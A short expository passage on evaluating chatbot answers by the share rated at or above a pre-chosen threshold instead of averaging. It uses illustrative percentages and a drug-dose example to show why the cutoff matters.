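The simplest alternative to averaging is to report the share of answers that are good enough, which doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are. The researcher describes an acceptable answer in words, sets the corresponding rating as the threshold, and calculates the share of answers at or above it.

A developer must choose the threshold before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could make either chatbot win. B beats A by 55% to 50% when the threshold is "4 or higher", but A beats B by 85% to 70% when it is "3 or higher". The threshold also has to mean the same thing to every rater. In Lyu and Thompson's workplace study, the share of answers each judge rated acceptable ranged from 3% to 98%.

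The share of answers below a cutoff ignores differences between scores on the same side of it, which is reasonable only if those differences matter little for the decision. For a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses, the most important cutoff may be between 1 and 2. A has 5% of its answers below that cutoff and B has 15%, so a hospital could reasonably choose A even if B's average were much higher.
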